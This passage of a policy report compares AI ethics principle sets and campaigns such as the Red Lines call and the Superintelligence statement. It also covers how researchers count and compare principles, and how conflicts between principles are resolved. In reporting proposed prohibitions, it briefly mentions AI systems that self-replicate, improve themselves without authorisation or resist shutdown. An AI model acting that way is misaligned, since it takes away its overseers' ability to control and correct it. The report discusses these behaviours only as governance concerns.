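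The other three sets add less. The Toronto Declaration applies existing human-rights law on equality and non-discrimination to machine learning. Its scope is narrow, but it has a firmer legal basis, because governments that discriminate through software are breaking treaties they have already ratified, whether or not they support the declaration. It also stresses that people who suffer discrimination need an effective remedy.

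IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design is mainly for engineers. One of its eight general principles, competence, is that the makers of a system should specify the knowledge and skill its operators need, and that the operators should have them. The OECD and UNESCO recommend training in general terms but do not ask makers to specify what operators need. IEEE also writes technical standards, so it could turn its principles into instructions for engineers.

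The Rome Call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy, all of which are familiar from the intergovernmental texts. The Rome Call is only roughly "non-governmental", since its first signatories included the UN's food agency and an Italian government minister, along with Microsoft and IBM.

### From values to limits

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) took a different approach by urging governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make those red lines operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, a policy non-profit, launched the call on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's session.

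More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Fifteen of the individuals have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and eleven are former heads of state or ministers. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

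The organisers do not endorse any specific red line, but offer examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One example would forbid giving AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed this ban in a text that AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates to March 2024. The organisers also rework the termination clause of the Universal Guidelines. Their version would ban the development of systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" if humans lose control. Developers would have to build in a way to shut a system down before control is lost, which closes the gap in the 2018 wording.

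The campaign demanded enforceable rules by the end of 2026, but its organisers suggested only that by then a UN resolution might invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers might launch them. The organisers have since held workshops and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries, but governments look almost certain to miss the deadline.

A month after the Red Lines call, the Future of Life Institute made a narrower demand in its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for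 a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories ranged from Hinton and five Nobel laureates to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures.

The same institute's 2017 principles set out how superintelligence should be developed. Its March 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while the 2025 statement has no end date.

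It also has no test for either condition. Nobody has said who would certify a scientific consensus, how many dissenters would break it, or which country's public has to approve. Even signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The second reading fits the words better, because a ban that ends on certain conditions is still a ban, and this one could last indefinitely.

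*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines both kinds of text, with 33 principles that include several outright prohibitions. A coalition convened by the Future of Life Institute released it on 4 March 2026. It repeats the demand on superintelligence and calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It also says designers must not build systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". This goes further than the Asilomar principles, which nine years earlier had called for strict controls on self-improving systems. Other clauses come almost word for word from the Asilomar list, including the one on delegating decisions to AI, so the two sets are not independent evidence of what people value.

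The demands grew broader during 2026. On 24 September, the organisers of the Red Lines call joined another group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that by 9 October more than 60 organisations and experts were calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

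People inside the companies have asked for less. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement whose signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not say that anyone should slow development yet.

Other recent statements focus on military AI and child protection rather than superintelligence. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* describes a June 2026 statement in which a coalition told states and technology companies to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In July more than 50 organisations and experts proposed ten measures to protect children, according to Save the Children.

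### Can campaigners say what states cannot?

A common argument for non-governmental sets is that they can be frank because they don't need the agreement of 193 governments. The record on military AI supports this. UN resolution 78/265 leaves the subject out, while the Asilomar, Montréal and kill-chain texts all address it directly. The three main intergovernmental texts also have no clause on superintelligence or self-improving systems.

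But governments can be frank too. All of UNESCO's members accepted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that the leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in September 2026 world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this but wanted practical solutions.

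A speech commits at most one government, and often none. So the argument holds for texts that many governments adopt together, but not for what a single government can say.

Campaigners also need a consensus of their own. At Asilomar, a principle survived only if at least 90% of participants supported it, so a little over a tenth of them could block any principle. The Red Lines call has signatories from rival countries and rival companies, and its organisers got them all to agree by leaving the red lines undefined. The Pro-Human Declaration is quite specific, even though its backers range from the religious right to the trade unions. But one backer, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability "will need elaboration".

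Campaigners are freer than governments in what they propose, mainly because they will not have to carry it out. A government that agreed to prohibit superintelligence would need a legal definition, inspectors with access to data centres, and some assurance that its rivals had stopped too. The Red Lines organisers discuss enforcement, and suggest national licensing and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence contains none of this detail.

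### Whom do they speak for?

Critics can fairly object that nobody elected the people who wrote these value sets. How much this matters depends partly on how they consulted others, and the Asilomar and Montréal texts are a good comparison on this point.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page describes its conferences as "invite-only". Before the 2017 meeting, the organisers distilled existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the guests, who came from academia and industry, about it. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing competing versions, and all the guests said which versions they supported. Members of the public could sign the principles afterwards but could not change them. The page now gives the number of signatures as 5,720 at the top and 3,542 further down.

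Montréal's organisers also started with a draft, built on seven values. According to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, they held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. The final text had ten principles, and Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dates it to 4 December 2018. It added headings for solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability, and dropped the one for knowledge. Participants therefore probably influenced the result, though the drafters might have made some of these changes anyway.

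The Montréal Declaration website claims "strong democratic legitimacy" for the exercise, which is too generous. A team of 18 wrote the declaration, 17 of them at institutions in Quebec, and the workshops informed their work but did not bind them. Asilomar's guests had more direct control over the wording than Montréal's citizens did. But Montréal heard from a much wider range of people, and its declaration reflects this by covering loneliness, working conditions and patients' relationships with their families and nurses, none of which are on the Asilomar list. It doesn't mention superintelligence, even though Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, helped to write it and had also signed the Asilomar principles.

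The Universal Guidelines come somewhere in between. The Public Voice invited comments on a draft dated 9 October 2018, only two weeks before the launch. By then more than 150 experts and 40 organisations from over 30 countries had endorsed the Guidelines, according to *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) by EPIC, an American privacy group. These supporters were geographically widespread but still mostly specialists.

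The newer campaigns have drawn broader support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the superintelligence signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and it is hard to think of a broader one. The same names recur, however. Bengio also signed the Red Lines call, the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration, as did Russell and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Counts of organisations also need care, because the Pro-Human list includes a tutoring business and a river club as well as large trade unions, and it lists CeSIA twice.

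The Future of Life Institute has used opinion polls to argue that the wider public agrees. In its October 2025 poll of Americans, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it could include people who want more regulation but still want to win the race.

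The coalition behind the Pro-Human Declaration met in New Orleans in late January 2026 and then finalised the text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a second poll, of 1,004 likely US voters, taken on 19 and 20 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. These polls are decent evidence that many Americans share the campaigners' worries, but they don't measure opinion in other countries.

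Groups from poorer countries have sometimes put other problems first. According to CADE, two coalitions with a total of 71 organisations told the UN in July 2026 that AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development". They also complained about the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies.

Fear of advanced AI extends beyond rich countries, though. Supporters of October's call for a moratorium include Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, and other members of IFEX, an international network that defends freedom of expression (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). All these groups are self-selected, but the guests at Asilomar were a much narrower group than the campaigners of 2026.

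## How much do the sets agree, and how is agreement measured?

Most sets of AI principles name much the same values. Transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy each appear in more than half of the documents in four well-known surveys. The extent of agreement is harder to measure, because the result depends on which documents researchers compare and how finely they divide up the contents. The OECD and UNESCO texts can come out as 50% or 92% alike, depending on those choices.

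### How researchers count principles

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the surveys at Harvard, was collecting new sets of principles as they appeared. In Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled noticing "some recurring vocabulary, but how similar was it really?" Researchers usually answer this question with content analysis, in which they sort passages of text into categories and count them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe each step in detail.

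Researchers start by choosing which documents to compare. Jobin and colleagues included documents that an institution had issued in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, that referred to AI in their title or description, and that took a view on what people ought to do. They found 27 through web pages that collect such documents, 28 through Google searches, 17 by following up references, and another 12 while they were working, for a total of 84.

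The next step is to write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. Some researchers write it in advance, while others build it from the documents as they read. Jobin and colleagues mostly built theirs from the documents, and ended up with eleven categories after merging two into others. Several are very broad. "Non-maleficence", a term from medical ethics for not doing harm, includes safety, security, precaution and protection. "Justice and fairness" includes bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision.

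One researcher on the team then read the 84 documents and attached 3,457 labels to their passages. Of these labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted those into the categories.

A careful team also checks whether a second person, working alone with the same codebook, would label the passages in the same way. The simple percentage of matching labels is too flattering, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree. Many researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

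κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 50 of 100 passages as about fairness, and their answers match on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 50 passages at random, their answers would match on about 50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is respectable but shows that the codebook leaves coders a fair amount of judgement.

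Jobin and colleagues report no such score. They settled differences by discussion and by checking their categories against the ethics literature. This is a reasonable way to reach a shared answer, but it doesn't measure how likely other people would be to reach the same one.

The last step is to count the documents in which each category appears. A document normally counts once per category, no matter how briefly or fully it covers that category.

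### The main counts, 2018 to 2023

Four other surveys used some version of this method. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) introduced an online platform of the same name for searching many sets of principles at once. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) mainly examined whether guidelines change what engineers do, but also tabulated the guidelines' contents. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 principles into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) had by far the largest sample.

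| Survey | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Categories | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | General AI principles set out item by item | 10 topics | One set covered all ten topics |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Systematic search in five languages | 11 principles | Transparency 87%, fairness 81%, non-maleficence and responsibility 71% each, privacy 56% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Recent, broad and internationally relevant texts in English | 22 issues | Privacy and fairness 82% each, accountability 77% |
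| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent documents, few enough to show side by side | 8 themes | Fairness 100%, privacy and accountability 97% each |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two existing collections plus web searches, in five languages | 17 principles | Transparency most common; reliability and safety 78% |

Fjeld and colleagues found the most agreement. Even their least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, appeared in 69% of the documents. This is partly because their themes are broad, with about six principles in each, so a document could qualify in several ways. They also chose prominent documents, whose authors had probably read one another's work. Jobin and colleagues, who included a wider range of documents, found no principle common to all 84. A review of 116 documents published by the Council of Europe (2020) also found no principle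 common to all of them.

The Harvard survey also grew over time. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) described an earlier version with 32 documents and up to 80 pieces of information about each. In the longer preprint of their own survey, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) report one of the Harvard survey's odder findings, that 88% of the company documents in Fjeld's sample referred to human rights, against 46% of the government ones. Both groups were small, so these percentages represent seven of eight company documents and six of thirteen government documents.

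Hagendorff's survey is the easiest to check because he printed the whole table. He ticked an issue only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the document was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions. Microsoft's principles, at 75 words, got six ticks under this exception. The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, at 108,092 words, got eighteen, but each counts as one document in favour of fairness.

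Adding one document changed the ranking of principles in Hagendorff's review. The preprint, Hagendorff (2019), covered 21 documents, and privacy, fairness and accountability tied for first place with 17 mentions each. The published version added a report from the AI Now Institute in New York. Privacy and fairness rose to 18 mentions, while accountability stayed at 17 and dropped to third. Corrêa and colleagues later gave Hagendorff's figure for privacy as 77%, which matches the preprint's 17 mentions divided by the published version's 22 documents. The published figure is 82%, or 18 of 22.

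Categories also affect what a researcher notices. Hagendorff wrote that none of his documents discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. This is hard to reconcile with his sample, which includes the Asilomar principles, which have a clause on superintelligence, and the OpenAI Charter, which is mainly about AGI. His table has no row for the subject. Zeng and colleagues did include a topic for AGI and superintelligence, and they found that most sets left it out, which is more believable.

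Zeng and colleagues were also the only team to automate the reading. They chose keywords for each of their ten topics, then found related terms using word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. "Fairness", for example, brought in "fair", "fairer" and "unfair". A person cut off each list of related terms at the first word that clearly meant something else. If any word on a topic's list appeared anywhere in a set of principles, they counted the set as covering that topic.

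This method was quick and repeatable, but it ignored the context in which words appeared. The paper points out that "race" belongs with cooperation when it follows "arms" and with fairness when it follows "gender". "Self-improvement" is a danger in the Asilomar principles, but a professional duty of researchers in those of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

A current language model would have no trouble with either word and could code thousands of documents at little cost. Researchers would still have to choose the documents and categories, and compare the model's labels with people's using a score such as kappa. If the codebook were poor, a model that applied it consistently would still produce wrong results.

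Corrêa and colleagues argued that a survey of what the world thinks should not select documents for fame, as earlier teams had done. They also objected that nobody could reproduce the earlier results because none of those teams had released their data, so they released their own. They added a category to their codebook only if more than ten documents mentioned the idea and it didn't fit into an existing category without changing that category's definition. After the team had divided up the 200 documents, one member reviewed all of them, which made the coding more consistent but also means that one person's reading habits affect the entire dataset.

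The larger sample allowed a comparison between types of author. Transparency came first among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among campaign groups (88.2%). The overall ranking therefore depends partly on who publishes most. If companies had published twice as many documents, reliability might well have come first.

All these surveys are now out of date. Nearly two-thirds of the documents in the largest one date from 2017 to 2019. Only about 2% were mainly concerned with long-term risks, a figure that would surely be higher in a sample that included the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Jobin and colleagues stopped searching on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its recommendation. (Corrêa and colleagues say that Jobin's sample includes the OECD text, but it isn't on Jobin's list.) The Jobin survey, one of the standard sources for the claim that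 the world is converging on AI principles, therefore includes none of the three main intergovernmental texts.

### Newer comparisons

More recent work has moved away from large counts. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) traced one subject, gender, through the main international documents, reading each text once for explicit references to gender and once for broader ideas, such as equality and non-discrimination, that could cover it.

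Explicit references to gender vary widely. The OECD recommendation mentions gender once, in a list of inequalities to reduce. The G20's AI principles repeat that mention because they copy the OECD's, although the ministers' statement they are attached to says more about women's access to technology. UNESCO's recommendation has a whole policy area on gender. The G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct don't mention it.

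A survey that recorded only whether each document covers gender would score the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO the same, and only the G7 lower. If it also counted implicit coverage, the G7 would match the others, since Cupać finds that its general concern with risk could extend to harms against women. The survey would then show complete agreement among the four, but not which of them ask governments to act.

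*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) is more optimistic. It draws on the Linking AI Principles collection, which by then held more than 100 documents, and identifies ten recurring themes, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and human dignity. It argues that these themes show real convergence between cultures. A Confucian writer may come to fairness through social harmony and an Islamic one through divine justice, but both accept that AI raises the question of fairness.

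The evidence for this argument is thin. Younas gives no counts and describes the method as an interpretive reading of the platform's keywords. Zeng's team chose those keywords to find what the documents had in common, so it isn't surprising that Younas found common themes in them.

### A worked example

A simple measure of overlap between two documents is the number of topics both cover divided by the number at least one covers. This ratio, the Jaccard index, runs from 0 when the documents share no topics to 1 when they cover exactly the same ones.

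The headings of the OECD's five principles cover eight topics, because some cover more than one. UNESCO's ten principles cover ten topics, if each counts as one. Six topics appear in both sets, so there are 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 distinct topics.

| Topic | OECD | UNESCO | Match by heading | Match by full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Heading of 1.4 | Heading | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Heading of 1.2 | Heading | Yes | Yes |
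| Privacy | Heading of 1.2 | Heading | Yes | Yes |
| Sustainability | Heading of 1.1, as "sustainable development" | Heading | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency and explainability | Heading of 1.3 | Heading | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Heading of 1.5 | Heading, with responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Text of 1.2 | Heading | No | Yes |
| Public awareness and literacy | Text of 1.3 and 2.4 | Heading | No | Yes |
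| Adaptive governance with many participants | Text of 2.3 and 2.5 | Heading | No | Yes |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Heading of 1.1 | Value of inclusiveness; policy areas on the economy and health | No | Yes |
| Human rights, rule of law and democratic values | Heading of 1.2 | Value of human rights and dignity | No | Yes |
| Proportionality and "do no harm" | No general rule | Heading | No | No |

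The overlap is 6/12, or 0.50, if we compare only the headings, which show what each organisation chose to put on its short list. It rises to 11/12, or 0.92, if we count anything mentioned in the full text, including UNESCO's values and both bodies' recommendations to governments, which leaves only proportionality unmatched.

Some matches are weaker than others. UNESCO covers inclusion and well-being in detail but says much less about growth, so the match on inclusive growth depends on the word "inclusive". The match on governance depends entirely on the OECD's recommendations to governments. A coder who counted only the OECD's five principles would lose that match, leaving 10/12, or 0.83. That coder would also have to decide whether a clause in principle 1.3 about fostering a general understanding of AI counts as a match on literacy. If it doesn't, the overlap falls to 9/12, or 0.75.

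The scores also depend on how a coder divides the topics. If a coder separates proportionality from "do no harm", as the UN system's own principles do, the duty to do no harm matches the OECD's safety principle. The full-text score becomes 12/13, still 0.92, but the heading score falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Splitting human rights, the rule of law and democratic values into three topics would lower the heading score further.

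A broader codebook has the opposite effect. Jobin and colleagues' categories put "do no harm" and safety together under non-maleficence, so the one topic that the OECD lacked disappears. Human rights, literacy and governance have no category of their own and drop out. Six shared categories remain, plus beneficence, which only the OECD has in a heading, through the word "well-being". The overlap by headings is then 6/7, or 0.86. (It would be 6/8 if the coder took UNESCO's "human determination" to mean autonomy.) *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* divides Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles into subcategories, which should make any two documents look less alike.

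A difference in length also lowers the index. Even if UNESCO's headings had included all eight of the OECD's topics, the score would have been only 8/10. Dividing the number of shared topics by eight instead gives the share of the OECD's list that UNESCO repeats, which is 6/8, or 75%. The OECD's headings repeat 60% of UNESCO's.

Any published overlap score needs to come with its codebook, because a figure of 92% depends as much on how generously the coder counted matches as on the content of the documents.

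### What a count leaves out

A tick in a table shows that a text covers a subject, but not what it requires. The General Assembly "encourages" governments to promote human oversight and UNESCO demands that humans make the final decision wherever the effects are hard to reverse, but the table counts the two equally. The OECD and UNESCO texts also differ noticeably in what they recommend on safety, fairness, sustainability, transparency and oversight. Counting only roughly equal duties as matches would remove at least these five and lower the full-text overlap from 11/12 to at most 6/12.

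Definitions vary just as much. Corrêa and colleagues compare two documents that are both counted as supporting transparency, one from the Chinese technology company Tencent and the other from the consultancy PwC. Tencent calls for audits and a right to know. PwC mentions neither, but wants explanations adapted to different audiences, since what satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a customer.

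The same researchers found that some documents define fairness as opportunities for everyone, while others define it as the absence of unjust harm. A company that offers a mediocre service to all might meet the first definition but not the second. Documents also differ on whom "human-centred" AI should serve. One refers to "the people" in general, while IBM's guide tells designers to follow the values of "your user group", which could be a police force.

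Documents in the same category can even contradict each other. Jobin and colleagues counted 28 documents that dealt with trust. Most called for more public trust in AI, but at least one warned against trusting it too much. Under responsibility, some documents said that humans must always be the ones held accountable for what AI does, while another allowed for holding the AI itself accountable. Under privacy, Fjeld and colleagues found a Chinese white paper suggesting that AI could gather information beyond what people had agreed to share, and an Indian discussion paper calling for the public to understand enough to give proper consent.

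Counts also usually ignore who a document is addressed to. Of the 84 documents in Jobin's survey, 24 were for the issuer's own staff or members, 10 were for the public sector and 13 did not specify an audience. A bank's commitment to protect its customers' data is therefore counted the same way as a think tank's suggestion that banks should do so. Counts leave out exceptions too. UNESCO says that "as a rule" AI should not make life-and-death decisions, while the Montréal Declaration flatly bans letting machines decide to kill, but both are counted under human control.

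Researchers could fix much of this by coding duties instead of topics, recording for each passage who must do what, how firmly, and with what exceptions. But every passage then requires several judgements, coders disagree more often, and the categories become so narrow that hardly any two documents match. Jobin and colleagues took a sensible middle course by reporting the counts and then spending most of the paper on the differences behind them. People who cite the paper for its five converging principles tend to omit those differences, although the abstract mentions both.

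### Whose documents get counted

None of the surveys used a globally representative sample. Hagendorff's covered only English documents, Jobin's covered five European languages, and Corrêa's covered English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. These surveys could include documents in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi or Russian only if someone had translated them. Even Zeng and colleagues, who work in Beijing, included just one Chinese set among their original 27.

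The surveyed documents come disproportionately from the United States and Europe. In Jobin's survey, the United States and Britain issued 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country issued any. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 documents, of which 121 came from the United States and western Europe, 11 from China, seven from Latin America, one from India and one from Africa. The low African count partly reflects the survey's scope. It included only guidelines, so it missed the data protection laws that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had, as well as academic papers on AI ethics by researchers there.

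This probably makes agreement look stronger than it is, since governments and companies in a few rich countries share legal traditions and often hire the same experts. It may also distort the ranking. Solidarity appears in six of Jobin's 84 documents and sustainability in 14. Yet when all of UNESCO's members negotiated a text, sustainability became one of the ten principles, and solidarity between richer and poorer countries became part of fairness. The most likely explanation is that poorer countries had a say at UNESCO and almost none in the documents Jobin's team could find. But the UNESCO text also includes transparency, privacy and accountability, so the usual list seems acceptable well beyond the countries that wrote most of it.

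Double counting is a separate problem. Jobin and colleagues counted two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and three annual reports from the AI Now Institute. Hagendorff's 22 documents include two from IEEE and four from AI Now, so they come from 18 sources. Among the issues mentioned least often in his set was the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and low-paid labelling work. Mentions of it rose from one to two between the preprint and the published version, but both came from AI Now, so the rise isn't evidence of growing concern across organisations.

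Copying between organisations, such as the G20's copying from the OECD, is harder to spot. A researcher could count each family of documents once, or report the results with and without the copies. But few authors list everything they borrowed, so the researcher would have to trace it by comparing the wording.

Whether copies should count depends on the question. They help to show how widely governments have accepted certain values, but they are no evidence that many groups arrived at those values separately. Younas treats echoes between documents as a sign of dialogue between cultures. That is fair as a point about acceptance, but the echoes are weak evidence of independent agreement, especially when most of them start in the same few countries.

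A common vocabulary has some value even if people mean different things by it. If two governments both have a principle called transparency, an official in one can ask an official in the other what a company must disclose, and they will at least be discussing the same problem. Twenty years ago there was no such list of principles to discuss. The surveys' counts are good evidence that this vocabulary exists and that it spread quickly, mostly between 2017 and 2019, but they are not evidence that the two officials would require the company to disclose the same things.

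## What happens when two principles conflict?

Two officials can agree on what transparency means and still disagree about when it should give way to privacy or security. The OECD text doesn't explain how to decide. UNESCO tells them to weigh the principles in context and within the limits of human rights, which rules out some answers but doesn't determine a single right one.

Some public agencies use a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. If an agency publishes the model's criteria, honest claimants under suspicion can show where the model went wrong, but dishonest claimants can learn how to avoid detection.

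### What the texts say about conflicts

The OECD describes its principles as "complementary" and says that people should consider them "as a whole". This advice is sensible because it stops a company from boasting about its system's accuracy while ignoring privacy. But it doesn't help someone who has considered all the principles and found that two of them conflict, whether over disclosure, the pace of development or access to models. The United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination is even more optimistic, calling its principles both complementary and mutually reinforcing.

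The OECD acknowledges that its principles can conflict. Its commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, warns that requiring an explainable system may make it less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a number people can understand. Explanations may also harm privacy or security, and the cost may fall hardest on small companies. The commentary suggests ways to explain a result, such as giving the main factors or saying why two similar cases came out differently. It gives no rule for how much accuracy or security to give up for explainability.

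UNESCO calls its values "complementary" but accepts in paragraph 11 that "there may be tensions between these values and principles". It expects anyone facing such a tension to assess the context, apply the principle of proportionality and comply with human rights. Any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary, proportionate and consistent with international law. UNESCO expects this process to involve consultation and impact assessment. For example, transparency and explainability may need to be balanced against privacy, safety and security (paragraph 38).

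### Three ways to settle a conflict

The simplest method is strict ranking. If transparency ranks above fraud control, the agency publishes everything, even if fraud rises sharply; under the reverse ranking, it publishes nothing, even if secrecy catches only one extra fraudster a year. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser version, in which an organisation picks whichever principle matters most in a given context. The paper calls this "winner-takes-all" and notes that it takes little effort, which is both an advantage and a weakness.

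The second method is to balance the principles case by case, with no principle winning automatically. Sanderson and colleagues describe a numerical version, in which an organisation scores each option on each concern and multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1. For the fraud model, the formula would be:

Total = (weight of transparency × transparency score) + (weight of fraud control × fraud-control score)

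The scores below are invented. The last three columns give the totals under different weights, with transparency's weight first.

| Option | Transparency | Fraud control | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.86** | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Publish the main factors and give reasons to people under suspicion | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | **0.75** | 0.78 |
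| Publish nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** |

Each option ranks first under one set of weights, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the answer. Balancing the principles without numbers has the same weakness, but the weakness is harder to see.

The third method is to balance within fixed limits. The agency first removes any option that breaks a limit, then weighs the rest. If people under suspicion must always be able to learn why, it removes "publish nothing". An agency that cares mostly about fraud would then choose the middle option, at 0.78, and lose very little by its own measure.

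UNESCO uses this third method. Its contextual assessment is a form of balancing, and its human rights requirements set the limits. Some limits are firmer. If a fraud model counted as social scoring, UNESCO's rule against that practice would apply without any balancing. Paragraph 141 adds that nobody may read the recommendation as approval for acts contrary to human rights. The recommendation also includes a little ranking, because paragraph 65 refers to the "precedence" of human rights in a passage about local customs and religious traditions.

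Medical ethics has a similar method. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions, from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, for letting one principle override another:

1. There is a stronger justification for the principle that wins.
2. Overriding the other has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
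5. The decision-maker minimises the bad effects.
6. Everyone affected gets impartial treatment.

Most of these conditions resemble UNESCO's ideas of necessity and proportionality, but the second is more explicit than anything in paragraph 11. That condition would require the fraud agency to show that secrecy has a realistic chance of working.

### Conflicts that are avoidable

Some conflicts between principles don't require sacrificing either one. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that arise only because of current technology or institutions. Strict trade-offs require a choice between values, and they argue that this choice should be made through a political process with extensive public involvement. Adding up costs and benefits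 can help, but "numbers often hide complex value judgements".

For the other conflicts, research may produce a way to get more of both values. For example, researchers have responded to the apparent trade-off between accurate models and understandable ones by looking for models that are both. But research takes time, and an agency that wants to use a system now must make the trade-off with the tools it has. Whittlestone and colleagues see this as another conflict, between the benefits of using a technology today and the benefits of waiting for a better version.

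The agency could partly avoid the conflict in the fraud case by checking applications more thoroughly before paying anyone, so that it depended less on a secret model afterwards. Campaigners made this argument about SyRI, a real Dutch system, before The Hague District Court (2020). The judges did not accept it, because the campaigners had not shown that better checks at the start would make the system unnecessary.

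### The fraud model under UNESCO's test

SyRI linked existing government files containing up to 17 categories of data and produced "risk reports" on people whose records suggested fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, saying that people could otherwise adjust their conduct. The court assessed the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Article 8 test is binding law and older than UNESCO's test, but the steps are much the same.

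**Lawful basis.** The agency needs a law that allows it to run the model and keep the criteria secret. UNESCO doesn't define a lawful basis. The Hague court said that under the European Convention, a regulation or judge-made law can be enough, but people must be able to find it and foresee how it applies to them. An internal memo from the head of the fraud unit would not be enough. The court left open whether the SyRI legislation passed this step, since it failed a later one.

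UNESCO's test also requires the agency to justify its secrecy, rather than requiring claimants to justify their request for information. This is because the test applies to limits on human rights. Paragraph 37 links transparency to the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, whereas catching fraudsters, however worthwhile, is not itself a human right. The position is less clear if publication would expose other claimants' personal data, because privacy is also a right.

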